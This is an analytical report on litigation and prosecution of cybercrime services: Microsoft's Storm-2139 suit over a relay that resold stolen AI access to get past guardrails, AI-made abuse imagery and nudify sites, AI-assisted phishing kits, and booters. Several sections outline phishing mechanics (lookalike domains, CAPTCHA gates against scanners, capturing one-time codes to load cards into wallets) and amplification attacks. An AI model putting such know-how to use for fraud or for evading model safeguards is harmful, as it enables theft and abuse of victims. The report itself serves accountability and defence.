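Defendants who appear in court can get a default set aside, at least for a time. Google sued two alleged operators of a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and obtained a default in February 2022. SDNY Blog reports that the two men then had it set aside, arguing that they had never received the papers and that the court had no authority over them. The judge later entered a default judgment against them.

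### The members inform on each other

When the court unsealed the file, the network's members began guessing at the John Does' identities in chat channels that Microsoft was monitoring. Some published the names, personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. Others wrote to the lawyers to blame someone else.

CyberScoop's *Microsoft IDs developers behind alleged generative AI hacking-for-hire scheme* quotes several of the messages. One writer described a chat server, allegedly Krysiak's, that sold Azure access for more than $100, and added, "The old guys you are trying to sue don't even sell anything." According to a message that Microsoft published, more than 3,500 people were using one relay. If that is right, the seven users in the suit are about 0.2 percent of its customers.

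Microsoft says the tips helped it name defendants. The amended complaint identifies only Yadegarnia as one of the original John Does, so the company may have added the other three men after the unsealed document began to draw tips. But the tipsters had strong reasons to lie. The person who insisted that the "old guys" sold nothing may have belonged to that group. Microsoft could check the messages against traffic from the seized site and any records it had obtained from hosting companies, but there is no report of a defendant challenging that evidence in court.

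### What has happened since

In February 2025 Microsoft said it was preparing criminal referrals in the United States and abroad, and in May it said it was referring more people. In a referral, a company gives evidence to the police, who are not required to act on it.

No arrest, charge or final judgment has become public since then. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's cases with entries up to June 2026, includes this one as FizzDogg and mentions only the court order and the seizure of domains. The list also reports prison sentences in Egypt and arrests in Nigeria that followed Microsoft's actions against phishing services, so the company would probably have reported a similar result here. An indictment could still be under seal. Microsoft's silence about the two Americans fits equally well with an open investigation or one that prosecutors have dropped.

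### The case for and against private suits

The best argument for a suit like this is speed. Microsoft announced the seizure three weeks after filing its complaint, while the FBI's investigation of VerifTools ran for three years before the takedown. Microsoft did not have to find or arrest anyone, or ask a foreign government for help. In a press release on another Microsoft case, the law firm Crowell & Moring, which represented the company, called proactive litigation an important tool against cybercrime. The firm earns fees from such suits, but Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails* (2025), an independent source, made a milder version of the point, noting that safeguards on AI work only when the technical and legal systems can enforce them.

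In *Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI “Hacking as a Service” Scheme*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) called the suit a positive move but doubted that it would matter in the end. Microsoft's complaint partly supports his doubt. Its lawyers wrote that the misuse of the stolen credentials would have continued past September 2024 if the company had not cancelled and replaced them. If so, Microsoft had largely stopped this abuse three months before it sued anyone, and the suit added names, evidence and a scare. The lawyers also allege that the scheme's communications continued until at least January 2025.

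The scare may have deterred these particular people, but it does not seem to have made relays rare. Cimpanu reported in September 2026 that the security firm Team Cymru had found more than 10,000 of them masking malicious AI activity from China. Those relays are not known to have any link with Storm-2139, and a suit against a dozen people could hardly have stopped them. But nobody in the Storm-2139 case is known to have gone to jail, so someone running a similar relay abroad has little to fear beyond losing a web address and being named in a court filing.

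Microsoft's allegations are also mostly untested, and some have already needed correcting. CyberScoop reported that the first complaint placed at least three providers outside the United States. One of the original three turned out to live in Illinois. The mistake did not affect the seizure, but the judge had granted it after hearing only Microsoft's side.

Mistakes can do more harm when a company picks the targets and a court acts before they can object. In 2014 Microsoft took over popular web domains belonging to No-IP, a firm that supplies web addresses to ordinary users and, unwittingly, to criminals. Techdirt's *Dangerous Ruling* (2014) called the collateral damage immense. No-IP said that Microsoft had never contacted it beforehand and that Microsoft's servers failed to keep the legitimate addresses working. The Storm-2139 seizure was much narrower, and there are no reports of similar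 damage.

A company also sues over its own injuries. The celebrities are not parties to Microsoft's suit, and any damages the court awards will go to Microsoft. Microsoft did notify the victims it could identify about the images and the case, and it kept their names and the pictures out of its filings.

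## Nudify sites and sellers of AI-generated abuse images

Some crime services sell sexual images of children that the operator made with AI. Others, known as nudify sites, turn a customer's photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Image sellers are easier to convict because they make and hold the illegal images themselves. The owner of a nudify site supplies a tool, and the customer chooses the victim. Many laws forbid making or sharing the resulting image but not selling the tool.

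### Operation Cumberland

Operation Cumberland was an international police action against a Danish man accused of selling AI-generated abuse images by subscription, and against his customers. Danish police allegedly identified 273 subscribers in 19 countries and alerted the authorities there, according to the Australian Federal Police announcement *Operation Cumberland* (2025). Police made coordinated arrests on 26 February 2025. The Record's *Global crackdown on AI-generated child sexual abuse material leads to 25 arrests* also reports 33 house searches and 173 seized devices.

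Candid.Technology's *Europol and 19 countries crack down on AI-generated CSAMs* lists 19 countries as taking part in the crackdown, of which 17 are European and the other two are Australia and New Zealand. The United States is not on the list.

There was about one arrest for every eleven subscribers, although the police expected to make more. A subscriber list shows who paid, but not what they downloaded or kept. Investigators in the Danish case could not tell how many images customers had taken, because the operator shared them through an online storage space. Police elsewhere therefore had to gather their own evidence. In Australia they searched the homes of two alleged subscribers, in Cairns and Toukley, and charged both men with possessing abuse material, which carries a maximum sentence of 15 years. Both men got bail, and neither had been tried when the AFP announced the case. Council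 of Europe's *Denmark, Bosnia and Herzegovina and others* describes how police in Bosnia and Herzegovina arrested a man in Banja Luka after tracing him through PayPal subscription data.

None of this required extradition, because Denmark dealt with the operator and the other countries pursued customers living on their own territory. But some of those countries lacked adequate laws, and Europol said that the lack of national legislation had made the work "exceptionally challenging for investigators", according to BBC's *Dozens arrested in global hit against AI-generated child abuse*. The Budapest Convention covers realistic images that only appear to show a child, but it lets members opt out of that part.

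### The trial in Denmark

The Danish operator is very probably a man whom a court in Randers sentenced on 8 January 2025, seven weeks before the arrests of the customers. The link is an inference, because the published judgments do not mention Cumberland. Both cases concern a man in Denmark who sold AI-generated abuse images by subscription, and the 2025 annual report of NSK, the Danish special crime unit that led Cumberland, has an entry on the first judgment over such material. The Record's date for the main suspect's arrest, November 2024, does not fit, because the Randers charge concerns images the man held on 15 November 2023. The Record may have confused the arrest with the indictment, which the court received in November 2024.

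Retten i Randers' *AM2025.06.12V* (2025), which contains the judgments of the Randers court and the appeal court, describes the man's business. He had made 36,209 images on his own computer. From March to November 2023 he distributed images through a website, a chat channel and a paid subscription, earning at least €3,329. If he was the Cumberland operator, that comes to about €12 per subscriber.

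He admitted the facts but denied that they were a crime. The Danish penal code forbade "reproductions or the like" of people under 18, and his lawyer argued that a picture of a child who does not exist is not a reproduction of anyone. The lawyer accepted that the ministry's notes to the law showed it was meant to cover such images, according to B.T.'s *Advokat kalder loven uklar i sag om AI-overgreb* (2026). But he argued that, under the principle of legality, people must be able to tell from the law itself what is a crime.

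The Randers court disagreed. Parliament had widened the offence in 2003 to include fictional images, and the court held that the test was whether a picture looked like a photograph, regardless of whether the child existed.

The man also said he had believed the images were legal. The court rejected this defence, and his own conduct counted against him. He had set up his site after other sites banned him for his pictures, he later became discreet about what it contained, and in July 2023 he wrote in a chat that he would be in jail within twelve months. The Wikipedia articles he cited were about cartoons. The court concluded that he had at least recognised that the images might be illegal and had gone ahead anyway. The appeal court found it enough that he knew what his pictures showed. Someone who makes and sells such images himself cannot claim ignorance of what they show, whereas a booter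 operator can claim to believe that customers are testing their own servers.

The sentence depended partly on how someone else had trained the AI. The prosecutor argued that the pictures had real victims because the models had learned from photographs of abused children. The Randers court found no proof of this and, largely for that reason, suspended a year of the 15-month sentence. On appeal, a police witness said he could not be certain whether real children had been involved. New Zealand Police (2025) had described Cumberland as a case with no real-life child victims. An operator who downloads an open-weight model may not know what data it was trained on, and a court may be unable to find out.

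In June 2025 the appeal court raised the sentence to 18 months, and five of its six members voted against suspending any of it. They cited the scale of the case and the profit motive, and said their view did not change because the images were fictional. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence on 15 October 2026. According to the court's summary, quoted in Jyllands-Posten's *Dom stadfæstet* (2026), the penalty should not depend on whether the people shown are presumably fictional. The case took almost three years, even though the defendant lived in the country and admitted the facts.

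By then Denmark had changed the law, in 2025 according to B.T. A bill in Folketinget, the Danish parliament, explicitly extended the offences of making, sharing and possessing abuse images to computer-generated ones, including those made with AI. The Supreme Court's ruling means that the older wording was enough.

The US federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit took the opposite view of possession on 25 August 2026. It ruled in *United States v. Anderegg* that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers having such images at home if they show no particular child. *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally* (2026), by the advocacy group PACT, says the defendant was a Wisconsin man accused of making and distributing the images as well as keeping them. The ruling on home possession would not protect a seller. But a customer in Wisconsin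 who only kept the images might have a defence that a customer in Cairns does not, even if both bought them from the same site.

### San Francisco sues the nudify sites

In the summer of 2024 a juvenile court in southern Spain sentenced 15 schoolchildren to a year of probation over AI-made nude images of their classmates. Fortune (2024) reported that the tool they had used was still online. That August David Chiu, the city attorney of San Francisco, sued the owners of the 16 most-visited nudify sites in the world.

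Chiu brought a civil suit on behalf of the people of California under the state's unfair competition law, which lets certain public lawyers sue over business practices that break other laws. The suit alleged breaches of laws against deepfake pornography, revenge pornography and child pornography. The unfair competition law allows penalties and an injunction.

The first defendants included Sol Ecom in Florida, Briver in New Mexico, Itai Tech in the United Kingdom and Augustin Gribinets, an individual from Estonia, according to The Express Tribune's *AI undressing websites face legal action as San Francisco files lawsuit*. Fortune also mentions a site based in Serbia. Chiu's office later identified more owners. The San Francisco City Attorney's *Second Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* names ten defendants and includes placeholders for 50 more. Two of the added companies,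 Defirex OÜ and CodeBionic Labs OÜ, have the Estonian abbreviation for a limited company in their names.

Briver settled first, under an agreement the court approved on 30 May 2025. The company must pay $100,000 and may never again run a site that makes such images. According to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025), Briver allegedly operated two sites, which allowed images of children as well as adults before they closed.

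Much of the work in a case like this is serving the defendants, which means delivering the lawsuit to them. A plaintiff can serve a defendant abroad through the Hague Service Convention, a treaty under which an office in the defendant's country delivers the documents. Britain and Estonia both belong to it. The treaty does not help when nobody knows the defendant's address.

Chiu told Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, that the city had served eight defendants by February 2026. One company, Briver, which was American, had settled, as had an individual, Richard Tang. The city was still trying to serve another individual, Gaofan Xu. It expected default judgments against Itai Tech, Defirex and CodeBionic Labs, which were apparently foreign.

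Fortune explained when the case began that the city could use a default judgment to obtain orders against the companies that supply a site's web address, hosting and payments. Several sites closed before any judgment because some companies that manage web addresses agreed to help during the investigation.

Chiu's count of closed sites rose only from ten in June 2025 to eleven in February 2026, so the pace had slowed sharply. He also said the sites were shut "at least in California", and a site that only blocks Californian visitors can still sell to everyone else, including Californians who disguise their location. The city's tallies count only closures, so they would not fall if a site reopened under another name. VerifTools reopened in less than a day, and there is no obvious reason a nudify site would take longer. Mantzarlis writes that nudify operators continue to profit.

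In June 2025, Meta sued Joy Timeline HK, the company behind the CrushAI nudify apps, in its home jurisdiction of Hong Kong to stop it from advertising on Meta's platforms. Suing in a defendant's own courts avoids the need to serve papers abroad or persuade a foreign judge to enforce the result. But Meta sought less than San Francisco did, since an app that can't advertise on Facebook can still operate.

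San Francisco has since turned to companies it can reach more easily. TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting from AI nudify* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Chiu sent letters demanding that Apple remove eight nudify apps from its App Store and that Google remove five from Google Play. Both companies are based in California, and each can remove an app without finding out who owns it.

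### Outlawing the tool as well as the image

San Francisco based its suit on laws about images rather than on a ban on nudify tools. Such laws work well against an operator like the one in Randers, and they also work against people who publish the images. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of real people without their consent, including AI-made ones. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized websites that had published fake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). Those sites displayed the images, but a nudify site may delete each picture as soon as the customer has it. Prosecutors then have to find a customer or a victim and trace the picture back. Chiu told Mantzarlis that it is almost impossible to determine which website made a given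 image.

A law against the tool itself lets prosecutors bring a case without a victim. They can make a test purchase, as the FBI did with OnlyFake, or examine the software on a seized server. The Budapest Convention's ban on criminal tools does not apply, because it covers only tools for attacking computers and data.

The British government put such an offence before Parliament in February 2025, in its Crime and Policing Bill. As introduced, the bill made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply an AI image generator made or adapted for creating child abuse material. The developer of a general-purpose image model would therefore fall outside the offence, but someone who modified a copy of the model to produce abuse images would commit it. In December 2025 the government said it would also ban nudification tools. These are mostly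 used on pictures of adults, and the original clause covered them only if they were built for images of children.

The European Union has also adopted a ban on AI tools developed to make this kind of material, according to Christel Schaldemose, a Danish vice-president of the European Parliament. She told the news agency Ritzau in October 2026 that she wanted strict enforcement and that the companies behind the tools must also answer for them, Jyllands-Posten reports.

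The drafters of the Budapest Convention worried about criminalising tools with legitimate uses, but that worry is much weaker here. In February 2026 a group of internet safety organisations called for a complete ban on nudify tools, saying "this functionality serves no good purpose". One signatory was Thorn, whose representative said it rarely asks for an outright ban on a technology. Banning only this function would not restrict the underlying model, which makes the ban more appealing but also limits its effect. According to Chiu's complaint, as quoted by KQED, older releases of open-source image models keep circulating after their creators add safeguards, along with versions that others have trained to make pornography. Shutting one site does not remove these files, and its owner or a competitor can use them to open another.

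Bans on tools also do little about an operator in a country without such a ban. Under double criminality, Britain could have a nudify operator extradited only if his conduct was also a crime where he lived. If that country punishes only making or sharing an image, he could argue that his customers did both. Prosecutors could answer that his own machines produced every picture, much as a booter's machines launch every attack. The prosecutors' argument is stronger against a website that generates the images itself than against a seller of software that runs on the customer's computer.

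### When the developer runs the service

Most nudify operators build on models that other people trained, but xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, both develops and runs Grok. A group of women is suing xAI in federal court in California over sexual deepfakes of them that they say Grok generated.

The suit against xAI avoids most of the practical obstacles of the San Francisco case. xAI is an American company with a known address, so the plaintiffs do not need to unmask the owner or send papers through a foreign ministry. The early disputes have instead been about procedure. xAI wanted the women to reveal their names, but in July 2026 the judge refused to make them, finding their fears of harm and retaliation reasonable (Law360, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). The company then asked the court to pause the case or move it to Texas, and by late September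 the judge had turned down both requests (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*).

A company in this position also has more ways to stop the misuse, since it can retrain the model as well as block requests and close accounts. A nudify operator can usually filter requests but has little reason to. If a court orders a company like xAI to take these steps, the company cannot evade the order by registering a new web address, as an anonymous operator can.

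Proving a crime would be harder, though. Grok does many things besides making images, so a law against tools made for abuse would not obviously cover it. A prosecutor would also have to show that the company intended the abuse rather than failed to prevent it. The women's case is still a proposed class action, meaning they want to sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The September ruling settled only where and when the case would go ahead, not whether xAI is liable.

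## Phishing services that added AI features

Phishing means tricking people into typing their passwords or card numbers into a fake website. A phishing service rents customers what they need to do this, and some services now advertise AI features. Police and companies have traced the alleged operators of the largest services to Nigeria, China and Britain. Of the operators discussed here, only the British one is known to have gone to prison.

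### From subscription to stolen card

Customers usually find sellers on the messaging app Telegram and pay in cryptocurrency. Microsoft's *Inside the takedown of RaccoonO365* reports that the company's investigators bought a RaccoonO365 kit for about $400 in bitcoin and used it to phish themselves. The kit included ready-written emails, copies of Microsoft's web pages and a tool that accepted up to 9,000 target addresses a day.

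A victim of RaccoonO365 received an email that seemed to come from Microsoft. The sender's address might end in rnicrosoft.com, where the r and n look like an m. The link led to two puzzles in a row that asked visitors to prove they were human. The puzzles made the site look secure and kept out the automated scanners that search for phishing pages. Next came a copy of Microsoft's login page, which sent whatever the victim typed to the criminals. Customers of phishing kits like this one normally read the results on a control panel, a private web page that lists each victim's details as they arrive.

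The fake pages also need web addresses and a server. RaccoonO365's main domain ran on a server in Germany, and the operators used Cloudflare, which also shielded some booters, to hide the server's location.

Kits that steal card details must also get the cards into mobile wallets, according to Krebs on Security (2025), a news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs. The victim gets a text about an unpaid road toll, follows the link and enters a card number. The kit immediately tries to add the card to an Apple or Google wallet on a phone the criminals control. The victim's bank sends a one-time code to confirm the change, and the fake page asks for it. Because the code expires within minutes, someone has to sit at a panel of phones while the messages go out. The criminals usually load several victims' cards onto each phone and wait seven to ten days before spending the money or selling the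 phone.

### What AI adds

AI can write phishing messages. Sean Farrell, a lawyer in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, says criminals now use AI to refine their messages until they are convincing, unlike the clumsy "Nigerian prince" emails of the past. He says AI also helps them invent lookalike web addresses.

AI can also build the fake page. The security firm Netcraft reported in April 2025 that a Chinese-language kit called Darcula had added a tool that generated and translated custom phishing forms, so customers could target banks for which the kit had no template. Google alleges that another Chinese group, Outsider, used its Gemini model to help generate phishing pages.

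The AI feature of RaccoonO365 is harder to assess. Shortly before the takedown, its sellers began advertising "AI-MailCheck", which Microsoft described only as a service designed to scale up attacks and make them more effective. The name could refer to a tool for sorting stolen mail or checking lists of addresses. Microsoft does not mention AI when describing the kit its investigators bought, although it later calls RaccoonO365 an AI-driven phishing tool in the same article. On this evidence, only the sellers' advertisement supports the AI claim, as was the case with OnlyFake's "neural networks".

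Most of the work in phishing doesn't require AI. A criminal can copy a bank's login page from the bank's own website, and Lighthouse, another of the Chinese kits, allegedly offered over 600 templates imitating more than 400 organisations. AI saves labour mainly where no template exists or where the kit's customer can't write the victim's language. It doesn't help with the one-time codes or the phones loaded with stolen cards, which people still have to handle. Lighthouse's sellers claimed to have more than 300 "front desk staff" around the world, according to the security firm Silent Push.

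### RaccoonO365 and the man Microsoft named

Microsoft's security staff noticed the RaccoonO365 phishing kit in July 2024. In September 2025 the company and Health-ISAC, a non-profit through which health organisations share warnings about attacks, sued in the federal court in Manhattan and won an order to seize 338 domains. They said in their complaint that the kit had hit at least 25 healthcare companies (Security Boulevard, 2025). Stolen logins are a common first step towards ransomware attacks, in which criminals encrypt an organisation's files and demand money to unlock them.

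The kit had stolen at least 5,000 Microsoft logins in 94 countries. Its operators had taken at least $100,000 in cryptocurrency, which Microsoft estimated came from 100 to 200 subscriptions. Microsoft also said these customers could potentially send hundreds of millions of emails a year. This figure describes their capacity, since 100 customers sending 9,000 emails a day would send about 330 million a year. In a later article, Microsoft dropped "potentially" and said they had sent hundreds of millions. If they had sent 330 million, they would have captured about one known login for every 65,000 emails, so they probably sent far fewer.

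Microsoft named Joshua Ogundipe, a man in Nigeria, as the leader. It published a screenshot of his LinkedIn page and said he was believed to have written most of the code. It said it had identified him partly because the operators accidentally revealed a secret cryptocurrency wallet. It also referred him to the police.

Nigerian police arrested Joshua Ogundipe, James Ogundipe and Okitipi Samuel on 20 September and 4 October 2025. They then cleared both Ogundipes, one of whom Microsoft had named. According to TheNigeriaLawyer, investigators concluded that neither Ogundipe had any part in creating or running the scheme, and that Samuel had used their information and devices without their consent. The Issues Magazine's *Police arrest man over Microsoft cyberattack* reports that a police spokesman called the two men victims of identity theft.

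The police case against Samuel rests partly on cryptocurrency records. Officers traced wallets linked to the scheme to Bitnob, an exchange, and to a wallet app called Exodus, and said that know-your-customer records showed Samuel as the sole beneficiary. Microsoft had bought a phishing kit and traced its $400 payment as far as an exchange in Nigeria. An exchange must tell the police who owns an account if they ask, but it has no such duty to a foreign company. If Samuel was using another man's identity, the evidence available to a private investigator would naturally have pointed to the wrong person. Microsoft's later article calls Samuel the suspected ringleader, but still lists Ogundipe among those arrested and does not mention that the police cleared him.

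Police said in December 2025 that they would charge Samuel under Nigeria's cybercrime act with offences including identity theft, creating and distributing malicious software, and aiding and abetting fraud. There is no public report of a trial, so the case against him remains an allegation. The spokesman said the prosecution would take place in Nigeria, but that the authorities could consider extradition if another country formally requested it. Even so, Microsoft's referral led to arrests within weeks, while no arrests have been announced from its referrals over Storm-2139.

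### Lighthouse

On 12 November 2025 Google sued 25 "John Does" in Manhattan over the phishing kit Lighthouse, which it said had harmed more than a million people in 120 countries. Like Microsoft's Storm-2139 suit, the suit combines racketeering (RICO), trademark and anti-hacking claims. The trademark claim is based on Google's logos, which allegedly appeared on at least a quarter of the kit's templates.

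To support its racketeering claim, Google has to show an organisation, and its complaint divides Lighthouse into five groups. One writes the software, one supplies lists of targets, one provides the means to send texts in bulk, one turns stolen card details into money, and one runs the Telegram channels. This spreads the operator's job across several businesses, so if the developers were removed, the others could still work with a different kit.

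Google announced the next day that Lighthouse had shut down. CyberScoop's *Google, researchers see signs that Lighthouse text scammers disrupted after lawsuit* quotes Silent Push as confirming that every Lighthouse Telegram channel it had tracked was gone, but the firm was still finding many active websites built with the Lighthouse code. Customers who already have a working phishing site may not need the seller's channel to keep using it.

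At a short hearing on 25 November, Google asked the court to turn its emergency order into a preliminary injunction, as Lee (2025) reported in *Google Gets Injunction in SDNY RICO Suit Against Phishing Scammers Using Lighthouse*. Google's lawyer said that the companies registering Lighthouse's domains had handed over 340 email addresses, which Google had used to notify the defendants. No defendant appeared. The lawyer said that Google had taken down two servers and about 2,100 of some 2,500 domains, and Judge Victor Marrero granted the injunction.

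The 2,100 removed domains are a large share of Google's list but a small share of the wider trade. In May 2025 Silent Push counted about 25,000 phishing domains active in any eight-day period across the "Smishing Triad", the loose group of Chinese kits to which Lighthouse belongs. ("Smishing" is phishing by text message.) The criminals change domains constantly, so even a complete list is soon out of date.

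Ford Merrill, a researcher at the security firm SecAlliance who has followed these groups for years, told Krebs on Security that the operators would probably vanish for a while and might return under another name. "But I don't believe for a minute they're going to close up shop," he said. Google, by contrast, called its legal action against Lighthouse successful in *Our latest fraud and scams advisory*, published in June 2026. The public evidence for that is deleted channels and dead domains, with no count of scam texts before and after the suit.

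### Darcula and the trouble with serving papers in China

Google sued over the Darcula phishing kit on 17 December 2025. The kit let customers with little technical knowledge send waves of texts offering, for example, free YouTube Premium, and collect the card details of people who accepted. Google alleges that the group behind it stole nearly 900,000 card numbers, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Sues Chinese ‘Darcula’ Group Over Alleged Phishing Scheme* (2025).

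That same month a federal appeals court made such suits harder. The owner of the trademarks in "Baby Shark", a children's song, had sued Chinese sellers and notified them by email. The court held that this was not valid because the Hague Service Convention limits plaintiffs to the methods it allows. The only one that might have included email is delivery by post, and China has objected to that, so plaintiffs must use the treaty's official channel.

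Brush (2026), in *Rakoff Hints 'Baby Shark' Mail-Service Precedent Is Unpopular*, reported that Judge Jed Rakoff thought the "Baby Shark" ruling might slow Google's case against an alleged Chinese phishing operation. This was probably the Darcula suit, since another judge has the Lighthouse case. On 9 February 2026, a Manhattan judge nevertheless granted Google an injunction against a China-based phishing group and held that electronic service on the defendants had been proper (Brush, 2026, *'Baby Shark' Ruling Doesn't Stop Google Anti-Phishing Fight*).

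The treaty does allow for emergencies. Transnational Litigation Blog's *SDNY Approves Email Service for Temporary Measures and Contempt* explains Judge Rakoff's decision the same month in a dispute over sports broadcasts in Mexico, another country that has objected to postal delivery. A court may issue urgent, temporary orders before the official delivery is complete if the defendants actually know about them, and it may punish people who disobey. But to enter a default judgment, a court needs power over the defendant, which it normally gets through proper service.

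This matters because the approach Merrill finds most promising for Google depends on a default judgment. Two Chinese companies, Tencent and Alibaba, host most of the phishing sites built with these kits. Merrill suggested that with a judgment, Google could ask both companies to shut down the sites it identified, and threaten to add the companies to the suit if they refused. Both have far more to lose abroad than an anonymous kit seller does. A temporary injunction might support the same request, but less strongly.

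### Outsider, and a model developer as plaintiff

Seven months after the Lighthouse suit, Google sued a third Chinese operation, Outsider. *Google brings first US suit over abuse of its AI products* (Swift, 2026) reports that Outsider allegedly rented out its phishing kit for as little as $88 a week and created more than 1.5 million fake websites. According to eWeek's *Google Lawsuit*, Google counted 2.5 million scam texts that the group sent to Android phones in two weeks, and Gemini played only a supporting role in the scheme.

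In this case, Google both developed the AI model and is suing the people who allegedly misused it. But it seeks remedies under racketeering and trademark law, which it could have sought even if Outsider had written every page by hand. The suit therefore gives little indication of whether a court would treat misuse of a model as a wrong in itself.

Outsider had operated since July 2023, so its customers could keep working while Google pursued Lighthouse and Darcula, and customers of other kits could have switched to it. This time the FBI acted alongside Google and, CyberScoop reports, seized domains belonging to the group's main servers, thousands of other domains, a Shopify storefront and roughly $100,000 from payment wallets. Officials estimated the losses at $1.9 billion. Google wrote in *How we're combatting AI scams with security, legislation and more* that "litigation alone won't end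 this", and asked Congress for new laws against scams.

### LabHost, whose operator lived in Britain

LabHost offered much the same product without relying on AI. It rented out fake websites that copied those of banks, delivery firms and other organisations, and charged between £200 and £300 a month for its worldwide package. London's Metropolitan Police led the operation that closed it in April 2024, and police in Britain and abroad arrested 37 people. The Metropolitan Police counted 2,000 registered users, who had created more than 40,000 fake sites. Europol put the number of users worldwide at about 10,000, perhaps because it included people who never paid.

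The stolen data included 480,000 card numbers, 64,000 PINs and more than a million passwords. Unlike Microsoft and Google, the police did not need to persuade a foreign government to act. Zak Coyne, a man from Huddersfield in his early twenties, had built and run the site. He pleaded guilty, and in April 2025 Manchester Crown Court sentenced him to eight and a half years in prison.

Britain's Fraud Act 2006 also suits this kind of case. It criminalises making or supplying an article for use in fraud, with a maximum sentence of ten years, so it covers the fraud tools that the Budapest Convention leaves out.

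Police also used LabHost's records to message about 800 of its users, showing that they knew how much each had paid, which sites each had used and how much stolen data each had received. The police figures cover what LabHost's customers stole before it closed, but not how much phishing went on afterwards or how many of those 800 people rented another kit.

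## Booter services: who was charged, and where

Booters are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. Police have pursued them since 2018 through Operation PowerOFF, a joint international campaign, and have closed far more sites than they have arrested people. The heaviest known sentence in the main booter cases is two years, while a British court sent the operator of the phishing service LabHost to prison for eight and a half years.

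### What the customer buys

Booter customers usually buy a subscription that limits the strength and length of attacks and how many can run at once. In a 2018 sworn statement, *United States of America v. Matthew Gatrel and Juan Martinez*, the FBI agent Elliott Peterson put a basic plan, which allowed attacks on one address at a time, at $25 to $35 a month. A "VIP" plan might cost $100 and offer ten or more kinds of attack against up to four addresses at once. Webstresser, once among the most popular sites, started at €15 a month, according to Verdict. NightmareStresser's prices ran from €25 to €19,999, according to Greig (2026) in *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*.

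Even a cheap plan can do more damage than its buyer intends. The FBI measured attacks of up to 30 gigabits per second from some basic plans. Peterson said some American internet providers connect up to 10,000 customers through a single device that can carry about 40 gigabits per second. He calculated that two such plans, together costing under $50 a month, could knock all 10,000 offline.

The operator pays for very little of this capacity, because the attack bounces off other people's badly configured machines. A request of under 100 bytes can draw a reply 60 to 70 times as large (KrebsOnSecurity, 2021). At 60 times, half a gigabit per second of forged requests becomes 30 gigabits per second of attack traffic, and the owners of the misused machines pay for the extra traffic.

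Some booter websites that look separate sell attacks from the same equipment. Others rent servers that a supplier has already loaded with attack software and lists of machines to bounce traffic off.

### The testing defence

John Dobbs ran IPStresser from Honolulu and registered the company in Hawaii in his own name. In December 2022 American prosecutors charged him with aiding and abetting computer intrusions. They say the site had more than two million registered users and launched 30 million attacks.

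In 2020, KrebsOnSecurity asked Dobbs why he was not worried (KrebsOnSecurity, 2023). He replied that he was "filling a legitimate need", since companies want to test their defences before an attacker does, and that a customer who attacked someone else's computer would be legally liable. He had earlier told a French news site that his customers had to sign a digital promise to use the service legally, whereas most rivals only asked customers to tick a box.

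Peterson called such terms "essentially a pretense". A bounced attack passes through hundreds or thousands of strangers' machines, so even a customer who targets his own server is using other people's computers without permission. Many booters also offered a "resolver", a tool that finds the internet address behind a website or a Skype username, which someone testing his own server wouldn't need because he already knows its address.

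The argument about strangers' machines is the stronger one because it holds whatever target the customer picks. It would not apply to a site that sent all its traffic from servers it had rented itself, though that site could still be breaking the law. Allison Nixon, chief research officer at the security firm Unit 221B, told KrebsOnSecurity that no terms of service could make a booter legal unless the operator verified that the customer owned the target. A booter could do that easily, for instance by asking the customer to put a code on the website first, but it would presumably lose most of its business.

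Dobbs's position resembles that of the suppliers in the 1940 *Falcone* case, who sold goods to illegal distillers. But those suppliers did not run the stills, whereas a booter's own servers send the forged requests. Dobbs pleaded not guilty in January 2023. It is unclear how his case ended, and there is no public report of a conviction.

### The trial of Matthew Gatrel

Most accused operators plead guilty, so no jury properly tested the American case against booters until the September 2021 trial of Matthew Gatrel of St. Charles, Illinois. Gatrel ran a booter called DownThem and a second business, AmpNode, which rented servers to people running their own booters. He had admitted this to FBI agents in November 2018 and given them two databases. The DownThem database recorded more than 200,000 completed or attempted attacks since 2014.

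With ownership settled, the prosecution mainly had to show what he knew and intended. His advertising helped, because a notice on DownThem promised customers enough power to hit "EVERY SINGLE ONE OF YOUR TARGETS", which suggests attacks on other people rather than tests of a customer's own website. The Justice Department's *Illinois Man Sentenced to 2 Years in Federal Prison* describes his customer support, in which he recommended methods for knocking out particular hosting companies and getting past protection services. He also demonstrated the service by attacking a prospective customer's intended victim and sending a screenshot to prove that the connection was down, which made it hard to argue that only his customers attacked people.

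The jury convicted him on all three counts after a nine-day trial, and in June 2022 a judge sentenced him to 24 months in prison, out of a statutory maximum of 35 years. His partner Juan Martinez, who had been a customer before he helped run the site, pleaded guilty and got five years' probation.

Gatrel appealed and lost. In *United States of America v. Matthew Gatrel* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit called the evidence overwhelming. He had objected to his customers' emails as hearsay, meaning statements made outside court and offered as proof of what they say. The court ruled that prosecutors had used the emails only to show their effect on him, so their contents did not have to be true. Nor did prosecutors have to prove that either service could cause damage, because a person can be guilty of conspiracy or attempt without succeeding. The ruling does not bind later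 courts, so the law on booters still rests largely on one jury verdict and a series of guilty pleas.

Test purchases play a limited part in proving that booter operators knew how customers used their services. In each of the cases it announced in December 2022, the FBI posed as a customer and launched test attacks, and in its 2023 cases it aimed them at its own computers. Such a test proves that the site works, but it also fits the claim that customers use these sites to test their own machines. Messages between operators and customers are better evidence. The Justice Department's *Federal Prosecutors in Alaska and Los Angeles Charge 6 Defendants* quotes an affidavit that cites "thousands of communications" in which both sides clearly understood that customers were not attacking their own machines.

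### American operators, 2018 to 2024

In April 2018 police took down Webstresser, which had carried out more than four million attacks, and acted against administrators in Britain, Croatia, Canada and Serbia. The following year they pursued its customers, using a list of 151,000 registered users.

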